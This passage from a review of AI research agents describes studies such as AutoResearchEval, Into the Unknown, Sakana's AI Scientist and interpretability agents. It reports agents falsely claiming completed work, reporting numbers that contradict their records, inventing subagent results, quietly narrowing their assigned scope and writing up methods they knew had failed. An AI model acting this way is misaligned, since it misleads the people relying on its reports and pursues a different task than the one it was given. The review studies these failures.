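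The reviewers were also coauthors of the study, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and publish the reviews. I doubt that bias explains the rejections, because anyone can check the reviewers' main objections, such as a circular measure and a conclusion that doesn't follow, and the agents' own reviewers raised several of them.

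The scaffold is a more serious concern. The fault in OpenClaw forced the team to reset the agent's session 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the personality project, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Despite the different numbers of resets, the two papers failed in much the same way. Some outside researchers thought that a scaffold with firmer constraints would fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story from August. Kapoor's team told *Nature* that it was still improving the scaffold and running tests. Kirgis and colleagues plan evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

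*Real science is harder than benchmarks*, by Mohammed Ahmed and colleagues, is a similar study from about the same time. According to Kirgis and colleagues, specialised agent systems wrote full papers in the natural sciences, and experts compared them with the originals. Because the originals were already published, an agent could have known the answer. The experts had not written the originals, so they knew the questions less well than the people who had.

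### A hundred questions from published papers

Two case studies can't show how common each failure is. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Prentis AI, looks for patterns in a much larger set of runs. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 tasks from seven scientific fields, selected from 5,878 candidate papers.

Each task was made from a paper split into parts. The agent received only two of them, which covered what earlier work had established and the anomaly or gap it had left. It did not see the paper's claims or conclusion. If the source were Michelson and Morley's 1887 paper, the agent would learn that physicists believed in an aether and that nobody had yet measured the Earth's motion through it. It would have to devise the experiment and interpret the result.

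Seventy of the tasks are open-ended, meaning the agent gets no signal from its environment about whether it is getting closer to an answer. The other 30 have an explicit target, such as the best published score. Eight pairs of scaffold and model each attempted every task once, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. In each run, the agent planned the work, searched the literature, ran experiments, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it.

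Fei and colleagues graded the open-ended reports on whether the research process was rigorous and consistent, not on whether the reports matched the published conclusion. An agent might report a number its code never produced, or describe a method it never ran. These faults can't be detected from the report alone, so a judge has to compare it with the code, data and logs.

Experts read complete runs and grouped the faults they saw into 45 failure patterns. Three of the experts then independently labelled a sample of 50 runs, refining the pattern definitions over five rounds until they largely agreed. An AI judge that could open files and run code labelled all 800 runs.

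To validate the judge, Fei and colleagues compared its labels with the experts' on the 50 sample runs. It agreed with them 92.1% of the time about whether a particular pattern was present. That figure is flattering, because most patterns are absent from most runs and two careless judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*.

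The judge's kappa was 0.75, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. A simpler judge that read only the transcript, in a single pass, had a kappa of 0.53. The better judge still missed about a fifth of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in seven of the failures it reported were not on the experts' list.

Even these numbers may be optimistic, since the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the definitions. The experts also agreed more readily that a report contradicted its code than that an agent had failed to rethink its approach, and Fei and colleagues treat the second kind of label as less certain.

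Their main conclusion depends partly on those less certain labels. They argue that the failures have a common source, the lack of a "metacognitive loop": agents are bad at comparing their output with their evidence, correcting it where the two conflict, and reconsidering their approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same thing in the shadow evaluations, which gives both findings some support.

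Fei and colleagues attribute this weakness to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same patterns appeared in all eight model-scaffold pairs. But six of the pairs used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. The design can show that a problem is common to many models, but it can't separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a better scaffold could supply the missing loop.

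Fei and colleagues decline to compare the 70 open-ended tasks with the 30 that had a target, because the two groups differ in field and in kind of contribution. All the tasks with a target involve extending, improving or correcting a method. Only the open-ended group includes tasks that involve explaining a mechanism, reconciling conflicting results or overturning a consensus. Any difference in failures could therefore come from the subject matter rather than the missing target.

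### Open problems with written conditions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more guidance about what a good answer would contain. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies. One would determine how much noise a quantum computer can tolerate before a particular algorithm's output fails. Another would test whether the way people perceive large colour differences depends on the separate types of cone cell in the eye. About half the studies have no single number to improve, so the agent must decide what experiment would answer the question.

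The scientists also stated what a successful follow-up would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into a detailed task description and a list of grading questions, and the scientists made 112 corrections. One task originally required an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The corrected version required it on at least four, and defined a substantial improvement as matching the older methods' best accuracy with no more than half as many measurements. The agents saw all the conditions in advance.

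The agents also received the original paper with its code and data, powerful computers and internet access. They had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold restarted it and prompted it to assess its work. This repeated for up to five rounds, or until the agent judged the work complete.

Lee and colleagues graded each submission on three conditions:

- **Integrity:** every claim in the paper must match the code and records.
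- **Completeness:** the paper, code and logs must include everything the task required.
- **Sufficiency:** the work must meet the scientist's conditions for success.

Each condition consists of many questions. A submission that passes *k* of a condition's *n* questions has a pass rate of *k/n*, and under strict grading it meets the condition only if *k = n*. A valid submission must meet all three conditions.

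None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was complete, and none met every condition for success. The results for individual agents differed a good deal, however:

| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed | Papers with full integrity (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of success conditions (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
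| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The headline figure of zero results partly from the strict rule. An agent with an independent 84% chance of passing each of a task's 30 questions would pass all 30 only about once in 200 attempts. Some requirements also concern record-keeping, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. Inadequate files or records counted against 128 submissions, while 83 missed the scientific targets. The newest models came much closer to the standard than Opus 4.8, the model used in the shadow evaluations.

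The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Some of these could be carelessness instead of deception. Opus 4.8 falsely claimed completed work in nine of its 15 papers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in its final drafts. In their runs, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case. Explicit checking may therefore remove some of these errors.

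### Grading open problems with an AI judge

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions in *Into the Unknown* and gave its own the highest marks. To check whether it was a reliable judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise anonymised papers by three other agents. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had met the research direction, and the judge agreed with all of them.

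The judge agreed with the scientists less often on matters the grading questions were not designed to cover. The questions addressed 97% of the weaknesses the scientists raised as reviewers, and the judge agreed on 80% of those. For criticisms of scientific quality and impact, the figures were 89% and 69%. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge rated the discussion as substantive because it included a long comparison with earlier methods.

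This check used criticisms, so it mainly tests whether the judge recognises failure. It can't show that the judge would recognise a successful paper. It also doesn't rule out that Astra favours its own work, because the scientists did not review any of Astra's papers. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rightly rejected two bad papers, but this doesn't show that they would recognise a good one either, since a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected those two.

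### Framing, judgement or persistence?

Most of the evidence suggests that more time and encouragement didn't help the agents, so giving up too soon probably wasn't their only problem. In the shadow evaluations, both agents received an extra day. The one on the personality project spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and neither paper reached the agents' own standard. GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget and ended with similar faults. In *Into the Unknown*, agents had no deadline and the scaffold restarted them, but an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they don't prove that extra time is useless.

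Errors of judgement account for more of the failures. Lee and colleagues examined 64 randomly chosen runs by hand and found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In one, Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launching program included them at only one. The agent then checked for completion against the launcher's list instead of its plan, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete although four planned experiments had never started.

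In other cases, the agent knew about the problem and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a model of the forces between metal atoms. Its method did worse than the established one on the full dataset and on three other metals, and missed the target for learning from less data. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues found insufficient backtracking of this kind in 34 of the 64 runs. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had accurate criticisms available, but gave serious faults about as much weight as minor ones.

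Framing is harder to assess because people chose the questions, so these studies can't show whether agents would choose bad ones. But a research question still leaves many smaller framing decisions to the agent, such as what counts as a personality trait and how to measure it. The agent on the personality project made these decisions badly. The agent on the alarm project replaced its question with an easier one, and 21 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues examined involved an unauthorised reduction in scope.

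In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, showing a model the grading criteria raised its scores by about a quarter. But the agents in *Into the Unknown* were given all of the scientists' conditions at the start and still failed to meet many of them. A clear statement of what counts as success is therefore not enough for current agents on open problems, because they must also check their work against it and act on the result.

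A direct test would be to let a person decide whether to abandon the current approach and start again during a run, and leave every other decision to the agents. If the papers became much better, the agents' main weakness would be judging when to change course. If the agents started again but still produced the same weak measures and hand-picked examples, the problem would be how they turn a question into an experiment.

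## Systems that choose their own research questions

Some systems also generate the research question, which people usually supply. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives an early example, a robot called Adam that by 2009 was forming, testing and revising hypotheses about yeast genes. People had designed everything around this process, including Adam's model of the yeast and the range of experiments it could run. Language models removed some of these restrictions because they can propose ideas on almost any topic. But people still decide more of the question than the word "autonomous" suggests.

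### From a workshop theme to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, is the best-documented pipeline of this kind. The 2024 version started from a human-written template, a small working experiment that it could modify. The second version, from 2025, wrote its own code from the beginning. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how the second version works:

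1. **Topic.** People give the system a research area. For its main test, they gave it the theme of a workshop about why deep-learning methods fail in practice.
2. **Ideas.** A language model writes short proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected result.
3. **Novelty check.** The system searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
4. **Experiments.** It gets a simple version running, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries many variants, and a model picks the one to build on.
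5. **Write-up.** It fills in a conference template from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
6. **Review.** A separate program writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a verdict.

People made several choices along the way. They listed example datasets in the prompt. To get an applied paper, they downloaded real-world datasets, including one on crop pests, and changed the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture and public health. They also chose among the system's outputs at three points. For each of the three papers they submitted, they picked one idea, one experiment and one write-up from these numbers of candidates:

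| Paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

Before the papers reached reviewers, people removed ideas that didn't suit the workshop or looked infeasible, code that did not test the stated hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations. They did not edit the text. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others at greater cost, but the filtering determined which papers the reviewers saw.

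The workshop, held at the 2025 ICLR conference, reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring one, but Sakana's team withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

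This workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three AI papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one being accepted would be 97%. The result therefore shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it matched the workshop's typical human author. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

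Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that the approach was "without any real novelty". In a later test, reported in *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated reviewer rejected all 15 papers that the system's second version wrote. It gave them an average of 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness.

### Why acceptance is weak evidence

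A more selective venue has also accepted a paper from an AI system. In 2025, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper from Zochi, a system built by the company Intology, for its main proceedings. But Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. Yamada and colleagues, who built a competing system, say that people also steered Zochi's experiments. So the acceptance is evidence about Zochi and its human helpers together.

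Peer review is also noisy. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In the counts that Yamada and colleagues use, one committee accepted 206 of 764 papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those 206. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 764 papers, or 27%.

Developers can announce their successes and leave out their failures, as they can with AI proofs in mathematics. AI systems now produce papers quickly enough for developers to submit them in bulk. Kong and colleagues describe a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 100 would have a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana's test is more informative than an announcement of a success alone because the team reported all three submissions.

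Using AI reviewers makes evaluation faster but introduces other errors. Yamada and colleagues measured their reviewing program by balanced accuracy:

*balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) / 2*.

The program scored 66% on papers from 2025, the same as a second human committee in the NeurIPS experiment, but it was more lenient. It accepted 83% of the papers that had been accepted and rejected 48% of the others. The human committee accepted 48% of the papers that the first committee had accepted and rejected 83% of those it had rejected.

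This leniency matters most when good papers are rare. At those rates, if 10 of 100 AI-written papers deserved acceptance, the program would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90. In *MLReplicate* (2026), ten AI-written papers passed an automated review, but the human experts who then read them were much more critical.

### Improving on published methods

ScientistTwo, a system from Google, produces much stronger papers than the AI Scientist, but it starts with more of the question settled. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) took 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. Each problem came with a published method to beat, datasets and performance metrics.

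The system lists the published method's weaknesses, proposes ideas to address them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It tries the top ideas on part of the data, drops those that do badly and tests the rest in full. It uses the results of both failed and successful experiments to develop the next round of ideas. Once it has a method that works, it checks which parts are responsible, writes a paper, and runs further experiments in response to an AI reviewer's criticisms.

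ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. In the subset for which Nam and colleagues calculated costs, the average was $3,765 per problem. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

Nam and colleagues scored the papers with two AI reviewers. One was ScholarPeer, which ScientistTwo also used to revise its drafts. The other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had no part in the revisions. For the 49 papers based on ICML 2026 problems, their acceptance rates were:

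| Stage | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one revision | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| After two revisions | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first revision seems to have improved the papers, since both reviewers accepted many more of them. The second raised acceptances only from the reviewer whose comments ScientistTwo was using. The other reviewer accepted two fewer papers, which could be chance but shows no sign of further improvement. The Stanford reviewer accepted 96.9% of the human papers that these problems came from.

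Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers written by humans. On average, they rated the two groups equal overall, but rated the AI papers slightly lower on method and higher on experiments. The comparison covered only problems on which ScientistTwo had beaten the published method, so it leaves out the system's failures.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, contrast this result with the shadow evaluations, in which experts rejected both papers by an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model ScientistTwo used for its coding and experiments. They take the difference as a sign that a better system can overcome a model's apparent limits, but note that ScientistTwo's problems came with programs that score a result. The scoring may explain the difference as much as the system does, and running ScientistTwo on a question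 without a metric would help separate the two explanations.

A score also lets a system make progress when most of its ideas fail. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes trying about ten ideas for each one that improved on a published paper, with people removing some of the weaker ones. It also cites another system that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 succeeded, or about one in 240.

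Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not consistently match papers that introduce major conceptual breakthroughs. They describe moving beyond "local algorithmic refinements" as future work.

### Agents with only a field to work in

Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, left much more of the question open in their experiment. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, a collection of papers and access to computing tools. The scopes ranged from a single topic in quantum algorithms for optimisation to an entire field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers and some relationships are not straight lines.

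The agents chose which problems to work on. Their instructions were to produce important, original and correct results, have a fresh agent review each one, and keep working after they had something publishable. Gusev and Bernal Neira supplied no scientific ideas, but they decided which of the agents' candidate topics should become papers, using the agents' recommendations.

Within a few weeks in 2026, the agents produced material for 45 theoretical papers, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, which nobody has carried out. Most of the work used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, through subscriptions costing $800 a month. Pay-per-use access would have cost more than $15,000.

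Many of the agents' boldest claims answer questions that people had already published. One draft claims to disprove a conjecture about approximating optimisation problems, and another claims to settle three conjectures about combining quadratic inequalities. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the agents find both their problems and their methods in the collection of papers.

Other drafts address new questions close to known results. One is about how large a heat bath (the surroundings that hold a system at a steady temperature) must be when two phases, such as liquid and vapour, coexist. Earlier work had shown that a bath of order *N*² is enough for a system of size *N*. According to the draft, the right scale is *N*^(3/2) for the systems it studies. If *N* is 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means a bath of size one million instead of 100 million.

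If the results hold up, the agents can find gaps in a literature and fill some of them. Choosing a gap is part of research, but the field's concepts were already settled, and earlier papers indicated what would count as progress. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether agents could recognise that a field was using the wrong concepts.

It is also too early to know how many of the results are correct, new and useful. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. They had not yet confirmed that the formal statements of the proofs verified in Lean matched the claims in the drafts. Another project they describe had the same problem. It collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and selected 77 results by automated grading, but experts reviewed only 15 of them and later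 found that one was already known.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also think human direction held their agents back. Their earlier tools, which let them guide the research and check every step, produced little. When they stopped intervening, they had results within a day. But they did not run the same models on the same problems with and without guidance, so better models could explain part of the change.

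### What happens when people carry out AI ideas

A system that chooses its own questions has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Two linked studies from Stanford University tested how well experts can make that judgement from a written proposal.

In one study, an agent generated research ideas on seven topics in language processing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the agent produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

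For the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent about 100 hours each on average and wrote a short paper, which other experts then reviewed blind. The average ratings before and after, out of 10, were:

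| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. Their final averages were also lower, but with only 43 projects, the differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas looked better as proposals than they really were, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better in the end.

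Poor execution probably doesn't explain the result. Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and thought the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. People working on AI ideas spent less time on average (94 hours, against 113), which may have contributed a little. The bigger limitation is that the ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and newer models may propose better ones.

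Ratings from before and after the ideas were carried out were also only weakly related in most cases. AI ideas that were rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting afterward. Experts reading a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, while later reviewers could see the results. Selecting AI ideas by reading them, as Sakana's team did, may therefore be less reliable than it appears.

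Models can learn to make some of these predictions. In 2025, a group including Si and Jiaxin Wen trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of published ideas to predict which would do better on a benchmark. With a literature search tool, the model chose correctly for 64.4% of a set of language-processing pairs, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Such predictions are one part of what researchers call taste. But both ideas in a pair shared a goal and a measure of success, so the test did not measure the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing.

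AI judges may also favour the wrong qualities when they assess complete papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language-model reviewers focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than experts do. A system that uses such a reviewer to choose its questions could produce sound but unoriginal work.

### Hypotheses for laboratory scientists

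Experiments in biology are too slow and expensive for a system to try thousands of ideas, so people usually choose what to investigate. With Google's AI co-scientist, a scientist writes a research goal, and the system's agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and revise the best ones. The scientist then decides which to test. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) calls this arrangement "scientist-in-the-loop".

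In one early test, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, it proposed the explanation they had reached after years of work but had not yet published: the DNA travels in particles that can pick up tails from different viruses. However, the co-scientist had access to a 2023 paper in which the group had described part of the mechanism. It combined the available evidence well, but the microbiologists had found the question and recognized that it was worth answering.

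Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in 2025, takes a dataset and a broad objective from a scientist. It then analyses the data and searches the literature in repeated cycles, using what it finds to choose the next analyses. In the company's evaluation, independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
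| --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |

This small sample shows a large gap. A scientist can check the first two types of statement by rerunning an analysis or looking up a paper. Interpretation requires judging what the findings mean together. A system that chooses its next question based on a faulty interpretation may spend many further steps on the wrong problem.

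### Who chooses the problem at AI companies

AI companies have run some of the largest projects, and most accounts of them come from the companies. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise two from mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line.

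The employee left every mathematical choice to Claude. Claude raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%, but did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. It had moved from the original question to a more manageable one. An agent in the shadow evaluations also replaced its question with an easier one, but its paper failed. One difference is that mathematicians already had an agreed measure of partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, so they could recognise the new result as valuable.

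In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The company claimed to have shown that a smooth external force can make a solution become infinite in finite time. The problem was on a well-known list of prize questions. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the proof by late September.

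How OpenAI came to work on the problem at that time is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been making progress towards the same result with help from AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing about their work. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had given its coding agent, Codex. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed the judgement that the problem was ready to solve, and that judgement would not appear in a record of what the agents did.

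Claims about AI research itself are harder to check. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who found no mention of this contribution in OpenAI's 81-page technical document about the models. Even if the estimate is accurate, it does not show who decided that the smaller model was worth training.

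## Interpretability and auditing agents

Research agents that choose their own questions usually also differ from other agents in field, budget and scaffold, so comparing them does little to isolate the effect of that freedom. Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside an AI model, allows a closer comparison because its tasks range from narrow to open within one field. In the narrow tasks, researchers give an agent one component of a model and ask what that component responds to. In the intermediate tasks, the agent must work out how a group of components does a job that people have already analysed. In the open tasks, known as auditing, the agent must find out what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for.

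### Explaining one component

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a neural network. An agent could test a function on any inputs and then had to describe the rule it followed. One function gave high values to words connected with road transport. GPT-4 began with six words, including "cat", "tree" and "car", and only "car" scored high. It then tested trains, boats, buses and aircraft, and concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles.

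Since the researchers knew every rule, they could score an explanation by what it predicted:

1. The agent writes a description in words. For functions on numbers or strings of letters, it also writes a program.
2. To score a description, a separate model reads it and sees three examples, one from the function in question and two from other functions. It picks the example that fits the description, and repeats this for ten sets of examples.
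3. To score a program, the benchmark runs it on test inputs. A program for a string function has to reproduce the outputs exactly. A program *g* for a numeric function *f* succeeds if its average squared error is small compared with the size of the function itself: *E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1*.

GPT-4 was the best of the models, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its result also depended heavily on the test. On string functions, its programs succeeded 23% of the time, while its descriptions in words scored 82% on a test of picking one example out of three, where random guessing succeeds a third of the time. A vague description can be enough to pick the right example, but a program has to get the details right.

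In this study, GPT-4 was better at finding the concept behind a function when humans guided it with examples. It scored 0.56 when it chose all the test words itself, and 0.89 when Schwettmann and colleagues showed it the outputs for ten words, two of them related to the concept. On its own, it tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. Letting it run further experiments after seeing the ten words did not improve its score. Experiments did help with factual relations, such as matching a country to its capital, where GPT-4 scored 0.74 from fixed examples alone and 0.92 when it could also experiment.

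The next step was to explain components of real networks, where nobody knows the right answer. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V. MAIA received instructions such as "describe the behavior of unit 487 in layer 4" of an image model. It could look up the real photographs that activated the unit most strongly, generate new images, and edit existing ones. For example, it could test whether a unit responded to bow ties or to the pets wearing them by using an image of a child wearing a bow tie.

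The scoring again relied on prediction, but it had to work without a known rule:

1. MAIA, a human expert and an older labelling program each write a label for the same unit.
2. For each label, a language model writes seven descriptions of images that should activate the unit and seven of images that should not. This gives a pool of 42 descriptions.
3. Another language model takes one label at a time and picks the seven descriptions from the whole pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
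4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the researchers measure how strongly the unit responds. A good label produces a large difference between the two sets.

The pool is meant to catch incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to both trains and dogs, but one method's label mentions only trains. If another method's label includes dogs, the pool will contain dog pictures. The unit will respond to these pictures even though the first label treats them as irrelevant, which lowers the first method's score. If all three labels omit dogs, no method is penalized for the omission. Rott Shaham and colleagues accept that the procedure mainly ranks labelling methods against each other.

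MAIA's labels were better than the older program's and often as good as those of human experts who had the same tools. On artificial units with known answers, human judges preferred MAIA's label to the expert's 53% of the time. In another test, an image classifier had learned to recognise dog breeds partly from the backgrounds of the photos. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's units and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to the dog. On photos with changed backgrounds, a classifier that used only those 22 units was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original. People still had to check MAIA's work for confirmation bias and for conclusions drawn from too few examples.

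Later agents have better models and more flexible tools, but many still do the same job. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that writes experiments more freely and can reuse earlier results. In *AnyBottle* (2026), an agent of the same type labels one visual concept at a time and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

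### Reproducing a published analysis

A circuit is a set of components that together perform one task inside a model. The best-known example completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Its components are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the other name into the answer.

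In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to redo part of the work in six circuit analyses published by human researchers. The agent received the list of components and 20 example sentences, and studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, such as replacing a component's output with its output on a different sentence. A final step grouped the components by function. GPT-5 then judged which human explanations each of the agent's explanations matched.

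The agent came fairly close to the human analyses, but it did no better overall than a much simpler system in which the same model received a fixed set of experimental results and answered straight away. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, without gaining a consistent advantage. Haklay and colleagues looked into why and found three problems with how they had measured success.

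Claude already had at least one of the answers, since it could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and describe what each one did without running any experiments. This was easy to miss because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the original paper's vocabulary, and didn't reproduce the published analysis perfectly. For other circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

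To see how far the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into its experimental results:

*shown result = (1 − α) · real result + α · scrambled result*.

Scrambling the experiments substantially reduced the agent's accuracy once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

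The human explanations were not always reliable either. One published analysis calls a head a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word (or piece of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and the judge would normally count that mismatch as an error. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary text samples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This percentage is straightforward to measure, but how high it must be to justify the name is a conceptual choice, which the published analysis left implicit.

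The third problem is that the score is based only on the final explanation. The agent often tested whether its ideas held more generally, for instance by replacing the people in a sentence with companies, while the simpler system could not run tests. Haklay and colleagues consider this testing an important advantage that the score does not capture. They may be right, but the tests did not lead to better answers by the only measure available, so the advantage is still unproven.

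They also tried a score that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that control where a head looks and, separately, the weights that control what it passes on. The average change gives a distance between two heads. They then asked whether heads in the same group were close together, using the silhouette score. For a head whose average distance is *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, this is

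*s = (b − a) / max(a, b)*.

It ranges from −1 for a head in the wrong group to 1 for a perfect fit. The averages for five of the circuits were:

| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent's groups | Simpler system's groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, in Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
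| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

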